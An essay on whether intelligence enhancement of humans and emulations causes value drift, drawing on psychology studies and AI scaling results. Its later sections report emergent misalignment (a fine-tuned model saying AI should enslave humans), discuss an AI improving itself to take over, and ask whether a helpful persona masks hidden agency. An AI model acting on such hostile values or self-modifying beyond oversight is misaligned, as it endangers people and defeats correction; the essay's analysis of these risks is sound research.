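Small changes to a personality add up faster when they all go in the same direction. Suppose each upgrade shifts someone's concern for strangers by 0.1 standard deviations (SDs), which is too little to notice. If the direction is random each time, the typical total after *n* upgrades is 0.1 × √*n*, so 100 upgrades move the person about one SD, well within the ordinary range. If every upgrade pushes the same way, the total is 0.1 × *n*, or 10 SDs after 100 upgrades, and no human has ever been like that. The second case is more likely if someone keeps enlarging the same part of the brain. A person who checks only for changes since the last upgrade will miss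 the shift either way, so they would need to compare themselves with a record from before the first one.

Forum posters credit Yudkowsky with calling an emulation's attempts to enhance itself "a desperate race between how smart you are and how crazy you are". Each upgrade makes the emulated person better at understanding and repairing their own brain, but may make them worse at judging whether it needs repair.

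Yudkowsky expected a similar problem in AI. Hanson (2008), in *What Core Argument?*, complained that there was little support for the idea that a single AI could improve itself enough to take over the world in about a week. Yudkowsky replied the next day that an AI built by people with shallow insight would at first improve itself haphazardly, making changes that increased its abilities but "may introduce value drift". Once it was clever enough to guarantee that further changes would preserve its values, it would keep whatever values it had by then.

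On this view, the dangerous period begins when a mind can change itself and ends when it can predict what a change will do. Anyone who altered their brain today would be at the start of that period. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also pointed out that people can't swap a faulty part of their brain for a working one.

A mind that could foresee the effects of its upgrades would have a good reason to refuse some of them. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he refuses it. But he refuses only because he knows what the pill does, and he wouldn't refuse small changes whose effects he didn't foresee.

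### Old circuits and a larger learner

Steven Byrnes's model of the brain suggests a more specific kind of failure. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. It starts life with no useful knowledge and learns how the world works. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits depend much more directly on genes. It triggers innate reactions such as hunger and flinching, and it supplies the rewards that the rest of the brain learns from.

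In Byrnes's model, the steering circuits can't interpret a plan to apply for a job or visit a friend, so they influence such plans through neurons in the learning subsystem that predict what the steering circuits are about to do. After a dog bites someone, for example, these neurons learn to predict alarm when the person thinks of that dog. If the person later considers visiting the dog's owner, the prediction itself sets off some of the alarm, and the plan becomes less attractive.

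This arrangement might not work in a much larger learner. The predictions are trained by events that the old circuits can detect, such as pain or a sweet taste. A mind that spent most of its time on very abstract thoughts would get little of this training for them, so its predictions about them might become almost arbitrary. A better planner could also find more ways to get a reward without the thing that the reward evolved to encourage, as people already do with artificial sweeteners and heroin. Byrnes developed the model mainly to think about AI that works like a brain, so applying it to enhanced people is an extrapolation.

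Human evolution provides some evidence against this kind of failure. People have about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have grown much less. People still get hungry, fear heights and love their children. Old circuits can therefore steer a considerably larger learning system, at least when natural selection has time to readjust them, which it wouldn't have in an enhanced person.

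Experiments on animals could test the model more directly. The mice with the human gene ARHGAP11B had a larger cortex and were less anxious. This could be a sign of weaker steering, but a calmer mouse may not be impaired. A better experiment would enlarge the cortex much more and check whether the animals still ate normally, avoided danger and looked after their young.

### A cap set by evolved goals

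The LessWrong writer bhauth hypothesised in 2023 that human intelligence is capped because the more people learn, the more they diverge from their evolved goals. The hypothesis combines Algernon's law with the idea of imperfect steering. If people who learn more also care less about what helped their ancestors pass on their genes, selection should at some point stop favouring more learning.

The hypothesis is true only if learning leads people away from evolved goals, this divergence reduces the number of their descendants, and, at about the present human level, the loss outweighs the advantages of greater intelligence.

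Good evidence supports the first condition. People take vows of celibacy, go on hunger strike and use contraception for reasons they have learned. But learning can also serve evolved goals in new ways. A parent who studies medicine to treat a sick child hasn't diverged from those goals.

The second condition is harder to establish. Bostrom and Sandberg noted that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies, but this isn't true everywhere. Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019) linked the intelligence test scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 to records of their children, and found that the men with the lowest scores had the fewest. In comparisons between brothers, men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while those in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more.

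Modern birth rates are a poor guide because selection must have set any cap long before reliable contraception. The closest living comparison is societies without modern industry. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined results from 33 of them and found a correlation of 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success, measured by surviving children or something similar. Status isn't the same as intelligence, but many goals people learn from their society, such as becoming a respected hunter or leader, apparently helped them leave descendants.

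There seems to be no direct evidence for the third condition. The energy a larger brain needs and the width of the birth canal could explain why selection stopped where it did, even if learning never changed anyone's goals. To test the hypothesis against these explanations, we would need to know whether more intelligent people in ancestral conditions had fewer children even when they had plenty of food and survived birth.

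The premises make the hypothesis possible but give little reason to believe it. If true, the hypothesis counts against the capacity claim, because it implies that evolution could have made people more intelligent and stopped for another reason. It gives only limited support to the stability claim, because someone who chooses to have no children has diverged from what selection favoured but may be acting on values they have held all their life.

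### Emulations and genetically enhanced people

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen expects more value drift in emulations than in people enhanced by other methods, for two reasons. First, structures below the cortex have an especially large influence on values, but their physiology varies more than the cortex's. Modelling them accurately would therefore take much more research, so engineers would probably get the cortex right first. Second, engineers would fill in details they didn't understand with whatever seemed to work, whereas in a person a normal childhood shapes those details.

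In Byrnes's terms, the result might be a good copy of someone's learning subsystem with a poor copy of what steers it. Such an emulation could remember its old life and pass a mathematics exam, and still not care about its family. It might also seem normal at first. Benson-Tilsen says scientists know little about processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds. If moods or attachments depend on these, a short conversation with the emulation wouldn't reveal the problem.

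This is a strong reason to test emulations carefully, but it concerns copying errors, not the effects of higher ability. An inaccurate emulation could have strange values even at ordinary human intelligence, and an accurate one would start with the original person's values. Benson-Tilsen also favours genetic methods, which he thinks are the ones that will work. He argues that they start from a normal human brain and that parents could also choose genes that favour sanity and good health.

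Genetic enhancement could still change what people care about. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of ways human intelligence amplification might increase the danger from AI, Benson-Tilsen treats kindness, conscientiousness and emotional regulation as separate from intelligence. He doesn't believe everything on the list, but he accepts that a method might affect interests or values directly, or distort a person by raising only the abilities that are easy to measure. He also points out that people who knew they were enhanced might think of themselves differently. That could change their goals even if the genes had no effect on personality.

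For children enhanced as embryos, the question is whether they would grow up sane and recognisably human. The term "value drift" doesn't quite fit, because there was no earlier person whose values could change. Their parents could only compare them with other children, whereas an adult who became an emulation, and the adult's friends, could compare the result with the adult's old diaries.

### Whether change is a problem

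The most common reply to the stability claim is that people's values already change all the time. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that people are usually happy about this, since their goals have improved by their new standards, and that enhanced people would probably feel the same.

Personality changes a great deal over a lifetime. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) used ratings that teachers had given to 1,208 Scottish 14-year-olds on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. When 174 of them rated themselves at about age 77, their ratings did not correlate significantly with the teachers' on any of the six. This may be partly because different people did the rating, and a more complex analysis found some stability in mood and conscientiousness. But few people would say that the participants had gone mad or were no longer the same people.

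But approving of a change afterwards proves little. Someone who lost all empathy might be content without it, and someone who lost nearly all their intelligence couldn't regret it. That is why the definition of value drift refers to what a person would have approved beforehand. By that standard, even growing up might sometimes count as value drift. One forum participant observed that five-year-olds want to be astronauts, while many adults mostly want to impress their friends, raise their children well and prepare for retirement. A well-informed child might accept the part of this change that comes from learning that few people become astronauts, but the rest might well disappoint them.

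A fast emulation would have far more time to change. At 10,000 times human speed, it would experience 63 years, the span of the Scottish study, in a little over two days. Even if enhancement didn't change its values, ordinary experience might make it unrecognisable within a month.

A better reply is that people could make changes slowly and undo the bad ones. Another reader suggested enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, then giving the brain a few years to adapt before enlarging it again. Restoring an emulation from a saved copy soon after a bad upgrade would erase little more than a day of the person's memories.

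Saved copies also help with judging the result. The upgraded version may be the worst judge of its own sanity, but the operators could run the old version and ask whether it approves of the new one. This works best for small upgrades. After a very large one, the old version might not understand the new version's reasons, and so couldn't tell whether they were wise or mad. Biological people have fewer ways to reverse an upgrade. They can stop taking a drug, but removing neurons that had spent years connecting to the rest of the brain would cause damage.

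### Personality across the normal range

Nobody can yet study a transhuman personality, but many researchers have studied whether intelligence and personality are related among ordinary people. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined 272 studies or samples with 162,636 participants. Openness, which covers curiosity, imagination and interest in ideas, had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.20. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, was next at −0.09. More intelligent people were also slightly less sociable and less orderly.

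These relationships are weak. If they continued in a straight line, someone four SDs above average in intelligence would typically be 0.8 SDs above average in openness, which is more open than about 79% of people. They would also be 0.36 SDs below average in neuroticism, which is still more neurotic than about 36% of people. Very intelligent people would differ from one another almost as much as everyone else does, since a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in openness.

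If ability and emotional balance were tightly tuned to each other, we might expect the ablest people to have unusual personalities. Anglim and colleagues' results suggest that they don't, although most of the participants were nowhere near the top of the ability range. Personality questionnaires also measure broad tendencies in behaviour rather than goals, so two equally open and conscientious people could want things as different as curing malaria and starting a war.

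### Mental health and recruitment

Two large studies of highly intelligent people reached opposite conclusions about their mental health. In *High Intelligence* (2018), Ruth Karpinski and colleagues surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Of these, 26.7% reported a diagnosed mood disorder and 20% a diagnosed anxiety disorder. The researchers compared these figures with national rates of around 10% for each.

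Camille Williams and colleagues (2022) used the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers aged 40 to 69. In *High Intelligence Is Not Associated with a Greater Propensity for Mental Health Disorders*, they compared 16,137 people whose intelligence scores were at least two standard deviations above the national average with 236,273 people who scored within two standard deviations of it. The high scorers were less likely to have general anxiety, with an odds ratio of 0.69. If 10% of the average group had the condition, about 7% of the high scorers would. The high scorers were also less likely to have post-traumatic stress disorder (odds ratio 0.67) or to be socially isolated (0.85), but they had more allergies.

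Recruitment alone could produce results this different. Suppose 10% of very able people have an anxiety disorder, the same rate as everyone else. Suppose also that those with a disorder are three times as likely as the others to join a society for clever people, perhaps because they are lonely, but only half as likely to volunteer for a health study.

| | With a disorder | Without a disorder | Share with a disorder |
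|---|---|---|---|
| All very able people | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Members of the society | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Volunteers for the health study | 30 | 540 | 5% |

Karpinski and colleagues found that 26.7% of the Mensa members they surveyed had a mood disorder. For a true rate of 10% to produce that figure, people with a mood disorder would have to be about 3.3 times as likely as people without one to join Mensa and answer the survey. That is a large difference, but some of the gap between 10% and 26.7% may come from comparing a past-year rate with a lifetime rate. A major American survey in the early 2000s found that 9.5% of people had had a mood disorder in the past year, but 20.8% had had one at some point in their lives. If the Mensa members counted old diagnoses, 20.8% is the fairer comparison.

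The UK Biobank result is more trustworthy because both groups come from the same study. If illness discourages able and average people equally from volunteering, it lowers the rates in both groups and hardly changes the comparison. The result would be misleading only if illness discouraged able people more. The volunteers seem unusual, since about 6% of those in the comparison were in the high-scoring group, when only about 2% of the population should be. Some of the high scorers were also probably lucky, because the tests were short. One gave people two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions.

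Military records avoid most of the recruitment problem, because Sweden once tested nearly all its young men. Catharine Gale and colleagues (2013) followed 1,049,607 of them for an average of 22.6 years. The risk of being hospitalized with bipolar disorder fell steadily as intelligence rose. But among men with no other psychiatric diagnosis, the risk was highest for the least intelligent and somewhat raised for the most intelligent, especially those with high verbal or technical ability. The old association between brilliance and mania may therefore reflect a small real effect, though one far too weak to make most brilliant people ill.

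### The ablest children

About one person in 44 meets a threshold of two SDs, so these studies provide little evidence about the very top. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, includes people with much rarer ability. It identified able American children by giving them the SAT, a university entrance test, before they were 13. The top group scored at a level that only about one child in 10,000 reaches, equivalent to an IQ of roughly 156.

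Even within the top 1% of ability, those in the top quarter earned doctorates and patents about twice as often as those in the bottom quarter. Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2013) found that 44% of the one-in-10,000 group had doctorates at age 38. This is some evidence against a capacity limit within the human range.

Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) examined the psychological well-being of 1,636 people at about age 50. As children, 1,020 of them had been in the top 1% in ability, 396 in the top 0.5% and 220 in the top 0.01%. Their well-being was above the average for national samples and had no meaningful relation to how quickly they had moved through school. Those who had lost touch with the study may have been less happy, and many participants had good jobs, which presumably helped. But if people at this level of ability were close to psychological breakdown, a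 follow-up nearly four decades later should have shown some sign of it.

The psychologist Leta Hollingworth was less optimistic about even higher scores. *Children Above 180 IQ*, published in 1942 after her death, describes 12 such children she found over more than 20 years. She thought that IQs between about 125 and 155 were best for a well-adjusted personality, because children in that range were bright enough to succeed and still had plenty of classmates who understood them. Several of those above 180 had trouble making friends, because children their age didn't share their interests or follow their games, and older children wouldn't accept someone so young.

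Hollingworth blamed these difficulties on isolation, not on the children's intelligence. A later study is consistent with this. The education researcher Miraca Gross followed 60 Australians with IQs of at least 160 for 20 years. She reported in 2006 that most of those who had skipped two or more school years had good friendships and were satisfied with their lives, while many who had skipped one year or none found it hard to get on with other people. If high intelligence directly damaged their personalities, moving to a class of older children shouldn't have helped. But schools may have been more willing to move children who were already coping well, so part of the difference could have existed before the children skipped any years.

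Hollingworth's scores also make the children seem rarer than they were. Testers at the time divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 180. On the modern scale, about one person in 20 million scores that high, and New York, where she worked, had only about seven million people in 1930. She could hardly have found 12 such children if the two scales were equivalent. The children were probably among the most able in the country, but not necessarily more able than the top group in Stanley's study.

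### Beyond the human range

Personality therefore seems to stay ordinary up to the top of the human range. The most intelligent people are mostly sane, and they differ from one another in much the same ways as everyone else does. This is fairly good evidence against a version of the stability claim in which sanity begins to fail just above the level of a gifted scientist. If Anglim and colleagues' correlations continued to seven SDs above the mean, a typical person at that level would have a fairly normal personality, more open than about 92% of people and more neurotic than about 26%.

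The evidence is much weaker for drastically transhuman minds. Linear extrapolation gives a sensible answer at seven SDs of intelligence, but at Hsu's 100 it puts openness 20 SDs above average, which is absurd. Failures can also begin suddenly. If steering circuits can cope with a learner only up to a certain size, everyone whose learner is smaller will look healthy, and their personality scores won't show how close they are to the limit.

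The most able people today probably owe much of their ability to many small genetic differences, whereas doubling one brain region or speeding up one rhythm would be a single large change. Data on very high scorers also include only people who were well enough to take a test, so they would exclude any combination of genes that caused both extraordinary ability and severe illness in early childhood.

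Hollingworth's explanation could become more important as ability increases. A lonely child with an IQ of 160 can eventually go to university and meet people who understand them, but the first drastically transhuman person would have no equals anywhere, and nobody able to check their reasoning. An emulation could make copies of itself for company, but copies with the same alterations might go wrong in the same way and agree that nothing had changed.

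## What the scaling of AI models shows

Engineers can rebuild an artificial neural network at ten or a thousand times the size and test it again, which nobody has done with a human brain. Larger networks have so far been more capable, and people often cite this against the capacity claim. Some of these networks converse in a consistent, human-like character, or persona, so they also have some bearing on the stability claim.

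### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Its loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. Its overall loss is the average over many words.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a network's connections. As long as the models had enough text and training, the loss *L* fell smoothly as the number of parameters *N* rose:

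L(N) ∝ N^(−0.076).

Doubling the size of a network multiplies its loss by 2^(−0.076), a fall of about 5%. Cutting the loss by 10% requires a network four times as large, and cutting it by a further 10% requires one four times as large again. Returns diminish, but under the formula they never stop.

The formula doesn't convert loss into ability, so even a small fall in loss could greatly improve what a model can do. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right word only from 13.5% to 15%. Suppose the same exponent applied to brains, with cortical neurons in place of parameters. A human has about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so a human's loss would be only 7% lower. Either brains don't follow this law, or a 7% fall in loss can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do. We therefore can't use the small exponent to argue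 that enlarging a human brain another 2.5 times would achieve little.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that, over a wide range of shapes, deep and narrow networks did about as well as shallow and wide ones with the same number of parameters. The evolutionary argument assumes that a brain's parts need to match one another closely, and these networks are evidence that not every learning system has this requirement.

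However, a model's size had to match the amount of training. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the large models of the time had learned from too little text for their size. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, learned from 1.4 trillion tokens and outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large that had learned from 300 billion. Both took about the same amount of computing to train. Results like this underlie Cannell's suspicion that a larger brain would need a longer education.

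### How fast AI is improving now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty from the scores of models that took several of the tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten points should mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but as with IQ, percentage comparisons aren't meaningful, so a model at 174 isn't 16% more capable than one at 150.

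The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, which charts AI trends. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds new tests, so figures from different editions don't match exactly (an earlier edition put GPT-4 at 125.8). In the latest edition, the best score rose 28 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 24 points in the next 15, so there is no sign of levelling off.

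Another measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On the chart that Globaia reproduces, this length grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, doubling every 129 days in recent years. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

An agent can complete longer tasks by making fewer mistakes, without having better thoughts. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 34 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, so halving the rate of mistakes roughly doubles the length of task it can finish at the same odds. A human mind that became very careful would improve in the same way, without having any ideas it couldn't have had before.

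High scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index. Performance varies by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives an OpenAI model from September 2026 a score of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering.

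These models are far better than any person at some things and worse than an ordinary office worker at others, so none of the three grades fits them. The steady rise of the index shows that networks can keep improving up to and partly past the human range, but it can't show that they will go on to reach drastically transhuman ability.

### How much of the improvement came from size

The cleanest evidence about size comes from models that differ in little else. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which share an architecture and have up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models gave better answers throughout, and answers improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. If the capacity claim applied to this design, the effects it predicts should have appeared first on those questions. But the study covered a limited range of sizes, and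 the leading models are probably much larger.

The effect of size is harder to separate from other changes in the leading models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, roughly when companies began to develop reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but by only 6 among models that don't reason this way. Reasoning probably accounts for a good deal of the 8-point difference, but we can't tell exactly how much, since companies may have put less effort into models without it.

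A later acceleration at one company also had little to do with size. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in the amount of computation used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI help with research explained about 80% of the speedup.

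That estimate falls to 1.4 times if the trend includes other companies' models, and METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Training compute kept growing at its usual pace, so the finding is about why progress sped up. Size may still explain much of the progress that would have happened without the speedup.

Companies rarely publish the designs or sizes of their best models. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, could only infer from its test of factual knowledge that Claude Fable 5 might be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Larger open models tend to score better on that test, and Fable 5 had scored unusually well. The claim that today's models have the same architecture as GPT-4 is therefore partly a guess.

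Even if the models' connections are the same, the way they learn has changed, and how a mind learns is part of its architecture. Engineers enlarged their networks and redesigned the training at the same time, which is close to what the weak version of the hypothesis says a brain would need. The recent history of AI is therefore weaker evidence against the capacity claim than the index suggests.

### One network, two scores

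The software around a network can matter as much as the network's size. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second harness kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories so that they still fit.

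| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the gap was wider at most settings. With no extra reasoning effort, preserving the model's earlier reasoning raised its score from about a third to nearly full marks. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the low scores had puzzled the company's staff because the same model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics.

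Someone who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notepad would also do badly at these games, however large their brain. An apparent limit on a mind may therefore come from how it stores and retrieves its work. If a person with a larger cortex did no better on hard problems, it might be because they could still hold only about four items in mind. Better external memory might then help more than adding neurons.

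The result doesn't extend beyond the human range, since people can solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. When the second harness preserved the model's reasoning, the model used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games.

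### What carries over to brains

Artificial networks, like emulations, aren't limited by skull size or slow axons. They also avoid the mismatch at the centre of the evolutionary argument. Training normally begins with random connections and adjusts all of them together, so the parts of a large network learn to work with each other at their final sizes. Like the animal experiments, this is closer to editing an embryo than to adding tissue to an adult. If a training run goes wrong, engineers can abandon it and start again.

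AI models and people also differ in how much experience they learn from. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is 10,000 times as many. Children also learn by seeing, touching and moving things, so the word count understates their experience. Still, the scaling laws apply to networks that receive more text as they grow, whereas a person with an enlarged brain would have only the usual number of waking hours in which to learn.

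If mammal brains share one general learning design, as Cannell thinks, and that design learns in much the same way as AI networks do, the networks would be more relevant to the human mind. Although researchers can't yet compare the learning rules directly, they can compare the results.

### Whether larger networks become more brain-like

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), by Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, examines how scaling affects models of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks to recognise objects, varying the networks' size and design and the number of training images. They then measured how well activity in each network predicted activity in the primate brain areas, and how closely the network's pattern of successes and mistakes matched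 people's.

Larger networks kept getting more human-like in their behaviour, but their internal activity became more brain-like only up to a point, whatever the design or the set of images. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) argues that as networks reached human accuracy, their resemblance to primate vision levelled off and in some cases declined.

So a network can come to behave more like a person without its internal workings becoming more like a brain's. The capacity claim depends on drawing conclusions about brains from the largest and most capable networks, and this inference is weaker because those networks stopped becoming more brain-like. However, the evidence covers only vision, and the limit on similarity may partly reflect noise in the brain recordings.

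Language models provide a case on the other side. One theory of the human mind holds that most processing is automatic and a small part of it enters a global workspace, which makes it available to the rest of the brain for deliberate reasoning and speech. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model has something with a similar function.

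Their method looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they measured how much each pattern of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The patterns with such an effect form what they call the J-space, which they found in a band of layers in the middle of the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the thoughts people can describe and control, as opposed to the circuits that adjust their posture.

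Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neuroscientific theory, wrote a commentary on the finding, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary isn't a wholly independent check because, as they explain, the Anthropic report was still changing while they worked, partly in response to their questions.

Nobody designed the model to have a workspace, so if training produces one, the human workspace may be a common solution to coordinating a large mind rather than an accident of ape evolution that enlargement would disrupt. But the model learned from text in which people describe their deliberate thoughts, so it may have acquired a workspace by imitating them. Training similar networks on data with no human language would help distinguish these explanations. The most useful test of the capacity claim would be to measure whether the workspace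 holds more as a network grows. If its capacity stayed the same in a network a hundred times as large, the limit on human working memory might be a general one.

### Models that learn from human writing

In his 2009 essay *Growing Up is Hard*, Yudkowsky warned about altering brains. Long afterward, a reader asked what the warning implied for language models. The reader accepted that making models larger isn't fragile in the way that altering a brain is, but suggested that they might inherit the limits evolution placed on people, because they learn from what people wrote.

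In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to imitate chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 95%. The network did better than the players it imitated because different players make different mistakes, and choosing the most typical move avoids most of them. But when the players were rated up to 1500, the network didn't surpass them. Imitation can therefore take a model somewhat beyond the people it learns from, but perhaps not far. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid even if no person could have written it.

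Stability raises the question of what kind of character a model acquires. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers an explanation for why AI assistants can seem surprisingly human. For example, one version of Claude told Anthropic's staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. The paper proposes that a model first learns to simulate many kinds of character in order to predict text by many kinds of people, and that further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

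A result known as emergent misalignment fits this explanation. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. On a broader set, the rate was about 6%. A model trained on the same code didn't change in this way when the user in each example had asked for flawed code for a security class.

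The code was equally bad in both cases, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about whoever wrote it. In terms of personas, a malicious character would secretly write dangerous code, and training made the model more like that character in general. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry that changing one part of a mind disturbs others, but the researchers changed what the model practised, not its size or wiring. OpenAI researchers also reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's usual behaviour.

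Researchers can also measure such changes inside a network. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. To find one, researchers take the model's average activity when it shows a trait, such as flattery, and subtract its average activity when it doesn't. Adding the difference to the model's activity makes it flatter people more. In two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, shifts along these patterns during further training correlated with changes in how strongly the models showed the traits, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97.

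An emulated person worried about value drift would find such a tool very useful, because it doesn't rely on the upgraded mind to judge itself. But it would need to work in a simulated brain, and it detects only traits that somebody has thought to look for.

### Whether errors become less coherent

A mind could also lose its stability without acquiring a new character, by becoming erratic. Hägele and colleagues asked whether more capable models fail in this way. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

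error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from giving different answers each time. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance, measured from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were more incoherent, though about as accurate. The extra reasoning may be a symptom of the incoherence, since a model that has lost track of the problem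 will probably write more.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks came closer to that point, but their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

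Higher error-incoherence doesn't mean more erratic behaviour overall. The figures below are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 20 | 2 |
| Variance | 20 | 8 |
| Total error | 40 | 10 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 80% |

The larger model is less erratic than the smaller one, with a variance of 8 instead of 20. It is more incoherent only in the sense that most of its few remaining errors are random. A person who changed in the same way would probably seem steadier to their friends.

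Randomness is also easier to correct than bias. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. At that rate, averaging four answers from the larger model in the table would cut its variance from 8 to 2. An operator could do something similar with copies of an emulation, but this would not correct value drift shared by all the copies or irreversible actions.

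In a survey within the same paper, some people ranked AI models, animals, organisations and well-known humans by intelligence, while others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. The survey is closer to the stability claim because humans were among those ranked, but it measures impressions, which could be skewed because a famous scientist's contradictions are better documented than a mouse's.

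### A character or a surface

On the optimistic reading, these models show that a human-like character can persist as ability grows. The best score on Epoch's index rose by 52 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2, while the leading models continued to act as polite and fairly consistent assistants. If the Assistant character accounts for everything the network does, the network's extra ability serves that character, much as an enhanced person's extra ability would serve the person.

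On the pessimistic reading, the character is a surface. The same network can play a villain or a child, so a calm persona may reveal as little about the network as a calm role reveals about an actor's temperament. Something else in the network might have its own tendencies, which would show only when they conflicted with the role. *The persona selection model* leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains, and whether any agency exists outside it. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask?* applies the theory to three ways of making models behave well and finds that, for each, the answer to its title question depends on this same unknown.

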